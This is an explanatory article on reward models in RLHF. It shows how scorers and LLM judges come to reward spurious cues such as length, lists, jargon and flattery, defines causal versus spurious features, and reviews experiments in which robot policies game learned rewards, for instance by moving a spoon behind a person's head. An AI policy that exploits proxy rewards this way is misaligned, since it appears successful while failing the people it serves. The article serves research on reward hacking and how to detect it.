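# Spurious and causal features in reward models: reward hacking as reliance on superficial cues

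## What is a reward model and how is it used?

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that takes a question and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers use this score in place of human judgement because training a chatbot takes far more judgements than people could supply. The policy is the chatbot that developers train with these scores, or whose answers they select with them. The intended criteria are the qualities that developers want the score to reflect, such as correctness and relevance. An answer's true reward is the score it deserves by those criteria, and its proxy reward is the score the reward model gives it.

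A reward model can score a worse answer above a better one. Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics cure a cold. One answer is "No. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics act only on bacteria." Another has four paragraphs with headings and a bulleted list, praises the question, and recommends a week of amoxicillin. Only the short answer is correct, yet a reward model might give it 1.4 and the long one 2.5. A likely cause is that long, neatly formatted answers were usually the better ones in its training data. Researchers call a feature spurious when it accompanies good answers without making them good. Many papers use "reward hacking" to mean a reward model's reliance on such features, while others reserve the term for a policy that gains proxy reward while doing poorly on the true reward.

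### From comparisons to a score

Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, and the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes advantage of this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write sample answers and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. For a second set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's own answers from best to worst. Each prompt had between four and nine answers, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), so one ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

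A preference pair usually records only which of two answers the labeller preferred. Labellers often mark how strongly they prefer it, but developers usually discard that information. The preferred answer may also be wrong, since it only has to be better than the other one. Labels increasingly come from language models instead of people. Lambert estimates that one human comparison in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a language model's comparison costs less than a cent. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the usual source of labels as human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

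To build the scorer, developers take a language model and attach a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token (the last word or piece of a word) into a single number. Accuracy, tone, length and layout all have to be expressed in that one number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, then connects scores to preferences. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

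$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

In the antibiotics example, the long answer leads by 2.5 − 1.4 = 1.1. Since $e^{-1.1}$ is about 0.33, the formula gives 1/1.33, or a 75 per cent chance that a judge prefers the long answer. A gap of zero gives 50 per cent and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged because the formula uses only the gap, so a score of 2.5 has no meaning on its own.

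Training adjusts the scorer until these probabilities fit the labels. The penalty for each pair is $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. If a labeller chose the short answer about antibiotics, which the scorer had given only a 25 per cent chance of being chosen, the penalty is 1.39. With the two scores swapped, it would be 0.29. Training therefore raises the short answer's score and lowers the long one's, and makes similar adjustments over many thousands of pairs. The calculation does not include the labeller's reasons, so a scorer can reduce the penalty by tracking correctness or anything else that helps predict the winner.

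### From a score to better answers

Once the scorer exists, developers can train the policy against it. The policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

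The first term is the average score of the policy's answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The second term penalizes the policy $\pi$ for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy has moved in the probabilities it gives to different answers, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty exists because a reward model learns from a limited range of answers. If the policy starts writing answers unlike any of those, their scores are based on few relevant comparisons.

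The other common method, best-of-N, draws N answers from the policy, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged and uses the reward model only when answering a question. Selection still shifts the distribution of answers users see, by a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Which reward model works best also depends on the method. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

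Both methods can over-optimise against the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a large reward model in place of human labellers. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the small models and scored the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score first rose and then fell. In their reinforcement learning runs, the drift penalty acted much like stopping early. It did not improve the large model's score for a given amount of drift, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

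The amount of drift worth allowing depends on how much data the scorer learned from. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Once K reaches log M, further drift gains nothing and risks harm. Because this limit is logarithmic, ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In both studies, however, the "true" reward came from another reward model, so the experiments measure how one scorer departs from another and would not reveal any fault that the large model shares with the small ones.

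Preference-based reward models are now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers often use a program that checks the final answer or runs tests. According to Lambert, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 finished its training on a mixture of such checks and preference-based reward models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes all of these as proxies, because each covers only part of what developers want. For instance, a program that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation.

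### Language models as judges

Developers can also use an existing language model as a judge instead of fitting a reward model. This LLM judge receives written instructions, the question and usually two answers. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt for getting a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. Unlike a trained scorer, which rates one answer at a time and returns only a number, the judge typically picks a winner and gives reasons. Developers can change its criteria by editing the prompt. They can also have it grade a single answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question, and use the grade as the reward.

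The same prompt includes instructions for the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Such instructions do not remove the problem. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four trained reward models and three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one surface feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. In one example of added length, a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise became a 41-word sentence that added little information. The researchers used 100 questions for each feature and had three people judge every pair.

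Averaged over the five features, the models went against the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people more than half the time. The judges picked the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for people. The models favoured lists in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but people liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them only about 15 per cent of the time. A strong preference for a feature is therefore not enough to show an error. The samples are small and the judges are models from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but they show that both reward models and judges are vulnerable.

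The weakness has a similar origin in reward models and judges. A reward model learns from labels in which responses with certain surface features tend to win. A judge is trained on human writing and human preferences, and a policy trained on its verdicts inherits its blind spots, as Wang and colleagues point out. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while machine labels have little noise and more bias. Noise tends to average out over a large dataset, but bias remains because the same mistake recurs in many pairs.

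### Correlation, confounding and intervention

All four reward models in that experiment were trained on the same preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from it and found that, when only one answer in a pair used list formatting, annotators chose that answer 65.5 per cent of the time. This correlation doesn't show whether the annotators liked lists or whether the answers with lists also happened to have better content.

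School essays raise the same difficulty. Longer essays tend to earn better marks, largely because students who know the subject have more to write. Knowledge is a confounder, a third factor that affects both length and quality and so makes them rise together. To learn whether length itself improves an essay, a teacher would have to intervene, for example by adding two hundred words of filler to one essay, changing nothing else, and comparing the two versions. A marker who judged by length would grade most of the class correctly but would overrate the padded essay, which is no better than the original.

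Length may remain a fair guide to quality as long as answers come from the same source as the training data. But once a policy in training is rewarded for length, it can add words without adding content, and the old correlation no longer holds. To find out what a reward model responds to, researchers therefore need to change features of the answers as well as measure correlations. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers because a plain correlation can mix the effects of several features.

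### Shortcut learning

Reward models share this weakness with other systems that learn from examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. A well-known example comes from the 2016 paper *Why Should I Trust You?*, for which researchers trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, deliberately chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

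They built this bad classifier on purpose to see whether people would notice. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had some training in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with it. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or background as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of each picture had driven the prediction, 25 named the cue and only three still trusted the classifier. The group was small, but the result suggests that trained observers can easily miss a shortcut when they see only a model's outputs.

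Models can also learn shortcuts that nobody planted. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the pneumonia rate there to make its predictions. Larger datasets do not reliably fix this problem, because they contain the same regularities.

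An ordinary test will not expose a shortcut either. Developers normally set aside a random part of their data for testing, so any misleading pattern in the training data appears in the test data too. In another experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?*, a classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones scored 94.0 per cent on held-out posts from the same collection, partly by using header details and authors' names. On a fresh set of websites it scored 57.3 per cent. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many of those cues, scored lower on the held-out posts, at 88.6 per cent, but higher on the websites, at 69.0 per cent. Anyone choosing by the held-out score would have picked the classifier that did worse on the websites. The same problem arises when a developer checks a reward model on held-out pairs from its own preference data. If longer answers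 usually won in the training pairs, they usually win in the test pairs as well, and a reward model that relies on length will get those pairs right.

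## What makes a feature causal and not spurious?

A reward model's accuracy on test pairs doesn't show which features ought to count, and neither do correlations in its data. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, illustrates this with invented food reviews. Suppose that 80 per cent of reviews about pizza are positive and 80 per cent of reviews about sushi are negative. The dish then predicts the sentiment well, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" doesn't change the sentiment. Now suppose that reviewers write "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often. Half of the reviews containing "wasn't" are positive, as are half of those containing "delicious", so neither word alone predicts the sentiment, even though changing "wasn't" to "was" or "delicious" to "disappointing" reverses it.

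Whether a feature predicts an answer's quality doesn't determine whether it affects that quality, so the formal definitions are based on how the quality changes when someone changes the feature.

### The formal definition

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, give a definition written for reward models. An answer $A$ to a query $Q$ has causal attributes $C(A)$, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and spurious attributes $SP(A)$, such as length and formatting. The true reward $R^*$ depends only on the query and the causal attributes:

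$$R^* = f^*(Q, C(A))$$

It follows that

$$R^* \perp SP(A) \mid Q, C(A)$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given". If someone already knows the question and how accurate and relevant the answer is, they learn nothing more about the answer's quality from its length.

The condition after the bar is essential. Suppose 40 of 50 long answers and 10 of 50 short answers are correct. If quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, long answers average 0.8 and short ones 0.2, so length and quality are strongly related. But every correct answer has a quality of 1 whatever its length, and every incorrect one has 0, so the relation disappears once correctness is fixed.

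The definition leads to two demands on the learned scorer. Invariance means that the score should stay the same when only spurious attributes change. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define it for any predictor $f$ as

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

where $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been if the irrelevant feature had the value $z$ and all else were the same. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two answers that differ only in such a feature should each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. Sensitivity means that the score should rise when a causal attribute improves and fall when it gets worse. In the antibiotics example, adding filler to the short correct answer should leave its score alone, while changing its "No" to "Yes" should lower it. A good scorer has to meet both demands, since one that gave every answer 1.4 would be perfectly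 invariant and useless.

Invariance has to hold for each answer, and an average can hide a failure. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the treatment effect of an attribute on a reward model's score as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\right]$$

where $X$ is the prompt and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the same response with and without the attribute. If filler adds half a point to some scores and takes half a point from equally many others, the treatment effect of filler is zero, but the scorer is still responding to it.

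Invariance also differs from a lack of correlation between score and feature. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, require the score to be unconditionally independent of the spurious features. Taken literally, this would rule out a perfect marker of the 100 answers above, whose scores would average 0.8 for long answers and 0.2 for short ones even though padding an answer would never change its score. Veitch and colleagues show that the right statistical test depends on how the data arose. In some cases an invariant predictor's output must be independent of the feature overall, and in others only among examples with the same label. Even then, a predictor can show the required independence without being invariant.

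### The causal graph

Srivastava and colleagues also express the definition as a graph, in which an arrow from one item to another means that changing the first can change the second. Arrows run from the query to the writer's intention, and from the intention to the text of the answer. The writer's habits, such as wordiness, also affect the text. The text determines both the causal and the spurious attributes. The true reward has arrows from the query and the causal attributes, but none from the spurious attributes.

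Length and quality can still be correlated in this graph if something about the writer affects both, as knowledge did in the school essay example. The way people select data can also create a correlation. Veitch and colleagues imagine a training set limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, horror will be correlated with high ratings in the training set. Likewise, length would be correlated with quality in a preference dataset that included long answers only when raters liked them.

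Srivastava and colleagues also assume that if someone repeated the whole process with different writers and labellers, the link from the query and causal attributes to the true reward would stay the same, while the correlations with spurious attributes might change. Eisenstein gives a reason to expect this in language. How often words appear together varies from one kind of text to another, but their meanings seldom change. For example, some reviewers might dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a complaint.

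A policy in training is in effect a new source of answers, so only the stable links are sure to hold for what it produces. But the preference data may not reveal which links are stable. *RRM* (2024), an earlier paper on training robust reward models, compares a causal graph in which a superficial feature affects the preference label with one in which it does not. It proves that ordinary reward model training cannot always distinguish the two.

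### Score, choice and quality

A feature counts as causal or spurious according to its effect on quality by the intended criteria. The word "causal" can mislead because a spurious feature may also have a causal effect on the learned score. Yang and colleagues draw an arrow from the spurious features to the predicted reward, and they set out to remove this effect. Similarly, a large treatment effect of length, as Reber and colleagues define it, means that length raises the score, not that longer answers are better.

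*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the true reward from the human label and represents biased annotators with an arrow from the spurious feature directly to the label. For any feature, we can therefore ask separately whether changing it, with everything else fixed, changes the learned score, the annotators' choices and the quality of the response. The table gives possible results for a hypothetical scorer and the short, correct answer about antibiotics.

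| Change to the answer | Learned score | Annotators' choices | Quality | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add filler sentences | Rises | No change | No change | Spurious, and the scorer relies on it |
| Replace the correct claim with a false one | Falls | Turn against the answer | Falls | Causal, and the scorer responds correctly |
| Praise the user's question | Rises | Shift towards the answer | No change | Spurious, and both scorer and annotators reward it |
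| Switch from British to American spelling | No change | No change | No change | Spurious, and the scorer ignores it |
| Add an invented journal reference | No change | No change | Falls | Causal, and both scorer and annotators miss it |

Suppose the more careful writers in the training data happened to use British spelling. British spelling would then correlate with good answers and be a spurious feature, but a harmless one, because this scorer's output doesn't depend on it.

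The scorer is wrong wherever its score and the response's quality change differently, and the annotators' choices help explain why. Annotators do not reward filler, so the scorer must have learned to reward it from something that accompanied length in the data. They do reward praise, so there the scorer has learned its labels accurately. The scorer and the annotators make the same error about the invented reference, so a developer who only compared their judgments would not detect it.

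Papers do not always distinguish these questions. Yang and colleagues first describe spurious features as having no causal relation to human labels, and later as having no causal influence on the true reward. The two descriptions agree on the filler in the table but conflict on praise, which changes the labels but not the quality.

### Length and lists sometimes help

Calling length and lists spurious in general seems wrong, because a numbered list helps someone assembling a bookcase and a two-sentence short story is usually too short. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe quality as depending on how far an answer is from the best level of conciseness, which is higher for a summary than for creative writing, so whether shortening an answer improves it can depend on the task. Reber and colleagues note that even helpfulness depends on the prompt,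 since a recipe may help with a question about cooking but not with one about history.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, found that text classification researchers were using "spurious" both for features that are irrelevant to the label and for features that are necessary but not sufficient to determine it. Replacing the director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" would leave the review just as positive, so a classifier should ignore the name. The word "not" can matter, however, when the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. "The differential will not grow" contradicts the statement that the differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. Many sentences with "not" contradict nothing, so the word is necessary in this example but not sufficient in general. A classifier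 should therefore neither ignore "not" nor always treat it as a sign of contradiction. When Joshi and colleagues removed such necessary features from a model's internal representation, its performance dropped significantly.

Lists are like "not" in this respect, since a scorer that ignored them everywhere would do badly on assembly instructions. The usual solution is to define each feature relative to the prompt, which the formula above already allows because the true reward depends on $Q$ as well as $C(A)$. For example, length is causal when a user asks for a 500-word story, but spurious when filler lengthens the answer to a yes-or-no question. This solution is sound, but it rules out any fixed list of spurious features, so someone has to decide which features are spurious for each kind of prompt.

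In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a general rule that a feature of an answer is spurious if it is independent of the prompt and the intention behind it. To apply the rule, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from the answer, and took a small error as a sign that the answer addressed the prompt. They tested the decoder on 300 preference pairs covering helpfulness, mathematics and safety. Its error was lower for a good answer than for a rewrite with the same facts in a different style in up to 87.7 per cent of cases, but it was lower for the preferred answer than for the rejected one only slightly more often than chance.

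Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that their score adds something that preference labels lack. It also shows that relevance to the prompt is a poor definition of quality. The false answer "Yes, antibiotics cure colds" is as relevant to the question as the correct answer. The rule also works poorly for refusals, because a safe reply to a harmful request can look off-topic. Lu and colleagues therefore switch their signal off when it conflicts too strongly with the preference label.

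### One edit changes several features

The definitions depend on changing one feature while everything else stays the same, which is rarely possible in text. In the example of added length from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the 41-word sentence about exercise also names jogging and cycling and mentions at least 30 minutes a day, which some readers would find useful. In their example of vagueness, the rewrite loses information instead. The original links exercise to less visceral fat, less inflammation and a lower risk of diabetes, and the vague version replaces this with general remarks about health and well-being. Vagueness here is therefore strictly a causal feature that lowers quality, and a scorer that rewards it has the direction of the effect wrong.

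Srivastava and colleagues accept that causal and spurious attributes can affect each other. Correcting an answer may make it longer, and a paraphrase meant to change only the style may alter a fact. Their mathematical analysis of their training method assumes that causal attributes do not affect spurious ones, so it does not cover corrections that add length. It is also difficult to specify which feature to change. Reber and colleagues point out that asking a language model to make an answer "more helpful" is not the same as asking it to make the answer more helpful by adding relevant information. They regard some such ambiguity as unavoidable.

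One possible reply is to require the reward model to be neutral to spurious attributes only when correctness and the other causal attributes are held fixed. A higher score would then indicate a fault if an edit adds only filler, but not if it adds good advice along with the length. This follows from the formula, in which the true reward is independent of the spurious attributes *given* the causal ones.

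Pairs that meet the condition are hard to find. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that complete answers usually need some elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. Someone also has to confirm that the two versions are equally good, and that person may miss the same errors as the original annotators. No such pair can exist for vagueness, because an answer cannot become vaguer without losing specific claims.

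A reward model can give causal features the wrong weights when those features rarely vary separately in its training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on answers rated for truthfulness and instruction-following, with labels built from a formula that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training data. As it rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent, but accuracy on pairs where the ratings tended to move in opposite directions fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent. Both features were causal, so sorting features into causal and spurious would not have prevented the error, because the models also needed the right weight for each.

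### Annotators may like the cue

If people really prefer answers with lists, it is not obvious why a reward model trained on their preferences should be neutral about lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues adopt a similar standard, in which the ideal model favours a feature about as often as people do, even if that is well over half the time. Researchers can measure this, and the standard seems reasonable for layout, since readers are good judges of what they find easy to read.

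This standard works less well for flattery. If annotators choose the flattering answer more often, a scorer that also favors flattery would meet the standard, whatever the developers wanted. So would a scorer that missed the invented reference in the table. The natural reply is to name the intended criterion and treat people's choices as evidence about it. A preference for lists may then be evidence that lists aid reading, but a preference for praise is not evidence of whether the answer is correct.

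Nobody observes the true reward directly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues say that their method learns "true" causality, and explain in a footnote that "true" means what the user believes to be true. An annotator can check a sum or a medical fact against an outside source, but may have only other people's judgement to consult on tone or layout. More time and better instructions can improve that judgement, but in such cases the line between a biased preference and a legitimate one is partly a matter of opinion.

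### Someone has to choose the criteria

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, studied how researchers decide that a correlation is spurious. In a first round they coded 65 papers, very few of which relied on a formal causal definition. Across the literature they identified four grounds for objecting to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a person would not use it, or it does harm. All four apply to the metal token in the X-ray scans. Flattery is harder to classify. It is irrelevant to whether antibiotics cure colds, and it can do harm if it confirms a user's mistake, but people respond to praise, so a reward model that relied on flattery might still predict their choices well on new data.

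Veitch and colleagues make judgement part of their informal definition of a spurious correlation, which is dependence on something "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". Eisenstein goes further and argues that no meaningful definition is possible without knowledge of the task. Neither view makes the distinction arbitrary, because once developers have chosen correctness as the criterion, whether a paragraph of filler makes an answer more correct is a question of fact. Two developers who disagree about whether warmth should count can still agree on how a scorer should behave under each criterion.

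A broad criterion such as "helpful" makes it hard to separate causal features from spurious ones, because almost any feature can be defended as helpful to somebody and annotators may apply the word differently. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions and prefer the jargon-filled answers they receive. Jargon may be a causal feature for the experts and a hindrance to everyone else. The annotator's expertise is also a confounder, since it affects both the questions asked and the answers preferred. A new group of labellers may therefore bring a different link between an answer's attributes and its reward, which casts doubt on the assumption that this link is stable.

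To study such differences, the researchers simulated one group of labellers who judged helpfulness and another who judged harmlessness. In the most extreme setting, each group judged only its own type of prompt. The scorers received the labeller's objective as an input, but their accuracy was just under 55 per cent when an objective was paired with the other group's prompts. The training data contained no examples of these pairings, so stating the objective was not enough.

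Developers can also have a language model choose the criteria. Srivastava and colleagues ask one to name the attributes that determine quality, and use five of them to build extra training pairs. If the language model leaves out an important attribute, none of the extra pairs will train the reward model to respond to it. The omission can also distort what the reward model learns about the other attributes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that leaving out a factor that affects preferences biases the estimated effects of the remaining factors.

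## Why does training on preferences teach a scorer the wrong features?

Even after developers settle the criteria, a scorer may learn different ones, because several explanations can fit the same preference labels and nothing in the training procedure favours the intended one.

### One equation for two weights

Imagine a scorer with only two features. It gives an answer $w_c$ points for being correct and $w_l$ points for being the longer of the two. In every training pair the correct answer is also the longer one, and annotators choose it 90 per cent of the time. That answer leads by $w_c + w_l$, so the Bradley–Terry formula fits the labels when

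$$w_c + w_l = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$$

One equation cannot determine two weights. The table lists three of the scorers that satisfy the equation, with the probability each assigns to the correct answer.

| $w_c$ | $w_l$ | Correct answer is longer | Correct answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.10 | 1.10 | 90% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.20 | 90% | 10% |

We cannot distinguish these scorers by testing them on held-out pairs from the same source, because each agrees with the annotators on 90 per cent of pairs and receives the same training penalty.

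The split depends on how easily the model picks up each feature. If training starts from zero and both features are equally prominent in the model's representation, every update raises the two weights by the same amount and they end at 1.10 each. If length is twice as prominent, its weight grows twice as fast and each unit of weight adds twice as much to the score. Length then contributes 1.76 points and correctness 0.44, so a short correct answer has only a 21 per cent chance of being preferred to a long wrong one. Length is easy to read off a text, while correctness can be hard to check. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this pattern in mathematics, where Bradley–Terry scorers struggle to learn whether the answer is right and rely on how detailed the solution is.

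To separate the weight on correctness, $w_c$, from the weight on length, $w_l$, developers need pairs in which the correct answer is the shorter one. In those pairs, the correct answer's score is higher by $w_c - w_l$. If annotators still choose it 90 per cent of the time, this difference is 2.20, the same as $w_c + w_l$ in pairs where the correct answer is longer, so $w_l$ must be 0. If annotators like length and choose the short correct answer only 70 per cent of the time, the difference is $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85. Solving the equations for the sum and the difference then gives $w_c \approx 1.52$ and $w_l \approx 0.67$.

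A scorer can learn to reward length for two reasons. The data may contain too few short correct answers for it to separate length from correctness, even if no annotator cares about length, or the annotators may prefer longer answers. Adding short correct answers fixes the first problem but not the second, because the scorer then learns the annotators' preference for length more precisely. Real preference data can have both problems, and either could explain the advantage for lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured.

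The contrasting pairs also have to be reasonably common. Suppose annotators ignore length, but only 100 of 10,000 pairs have a shorter correct answer. The standard error of $w_l$ is then about 0.17, so a length weight of 0.2 could easily arise by chance. Collecting ten times as many pairs with a longer correct answer would hardly reduce that error.

### Accurate scorers and failed robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) carried out the first systematic study of this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used simulated robots so they could write down the true reward and check each result against it. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

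For each task, the researchers took a well-trained policy and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. This produced 324 recordings of varied quality. They compared every recording with every other, which gave 52,326 pairs, and used the true reward to label each pair, so the labels contained no mistakes. The scorer also received all the information that the true reward depended on. They then trained a policy against the scorer for a million steps and compared it with a policy trained on the true reward.

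| Task | Scorer's test accuracy | Success, scorer trained on 780 pairs | Success, scorer trained on 52,326 pairs | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 4.0% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The accuracy figures are for the scorers trained on 52,326 pairs and tested on 1,770 pairs from separate recordings. More training data helped considerably in Feeding but hardly at all in the other two tasks.

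The scorers rated the failed policies above the successful ones, so poor policy training does not explain these failures. In Feeding, the policy trained against the scorer averaged 277 points from the scorer and −27 from the true reward. The policy trained on the true reward averaged 124 from the scorer and 129 from the true reward. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, where the learned reward has a low test error but a policy optimised against it scores badly on the true reward.

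The feeding robot shows how such an error can pass the test. In nearly all the recorded movements, the spoon approached the mouth from in front of the face. The spoon's signed position is its position along a line through the mouth, positive in front and negative behind. In front of the mouth, signed position equals distance, so a scorer that rewards a low signed position ranks movements exactly as one that rewards a short distance. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, however, the distance is 10 but the signed position is −10, so the scorer that rewards a low signed position rates that point above the mouth itself, which is at 0. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

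The spoon's position relative to the mouth is a causal feature, so the scorer used the right input but learned the wrong function of it. Here too, the training data lacked a contrast, since recordings of spoons behind the head would have distinguished the wrong function from the right one. Deleting irrelevant inputs cannot fix this kind of error, and it did not help in Feeding.

In Reacher, the main problem was a distractor, an input with no bearing on the true reward. In the recordings, high reward was slightly correlated with fast joint rotation. The scorer correctly rated a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it gave the highest score to an arm that folded and then spun faster than in any recording. When the researchers removed the distractors from the scorer's input, performance improved drastically, and it fell almost linearly as they added more of them back.

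Using a larger network did not reliably help either. In one comparison, the researchers measured each learned reward's distance from the true reward, where zero means the two are equivalent. The larger network's reward was closer to the true one on the kind of behaviour in the recordings (0.210 versus 0.233 for the smaller network), but further from it on the behaviour of the trained policies (0.707 versus 0.598).

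The results differed on another task, in which a simulated cheetah has to run. When trained on at least 7,140 pairs, the scorer ranked policies roughly as the true reward did. That reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the scorer received directly as an input. Training on preferences can therefore avoid misidentification, at least when quality depends on one easily visible feature. All the scorers in the study were small networks trained from scratch, so their success rates don't predict how well language models would do, since those have already learned far more before preference training.

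### Noisy labels and hidden causes

Random labelling errors can harm a policy even though they do not favour any particular feature. Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of imperfect annotator. The first chose according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better recording. The second gave less weight to earlier events, the third skipped pairs in which both recordings were poor, and the fourth gave the wrong label 10 per cent of the time. Policy performance dropped sharply, but the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. With the first and third annotators, it was at least as high as with perfect labels.

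The probabilistic annotator mislabelled under 3 per cent of pairs in the runs where the researchers counted errors. Adding more pairs with the same error rate appeared to make the policies worse. Again the learned reward was closer to the true one on the recorded behaviour and further from it on the policy's behaviour. The study doesn't establish why such mild noise did so much damage. For the annotator who skipped pairs, the damage likely came less from noise than from a lack of comparisons between two bad outcomes, which left the scorer with little information about which failures were worse.

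A scorer can also lack access to what annotators care about. In another version of Feeding, the researchers removed causal information such as where the food was. The policy trained against this scorer succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97.3 per cent when the scorer received the information. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same restricted view succeeded 99 per cent of the time when trained on the true reward, so it did not need the missing information to do the task.

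In the two-weight example, a scorer that cannot detect correctness learns to reward length instead. Suppose the correct answer is longer in 80 per cent of pairs and annotators choose it 90 per cent of the time whatever its length. The longer answer then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74 per cent of the time. Given enough data, a scorer with access to both features learns a length weight of zero. A scorer with access only to length learns $w_l = \ln(0.74/0.26)$, or about 1.05, even though the annotators ignore length and the dataset contains many pairs in which the shorter answer is correct. Most real scorers fall between these cases because they detect some errors and miss others, and length is a partial proxy for the errors they miss.

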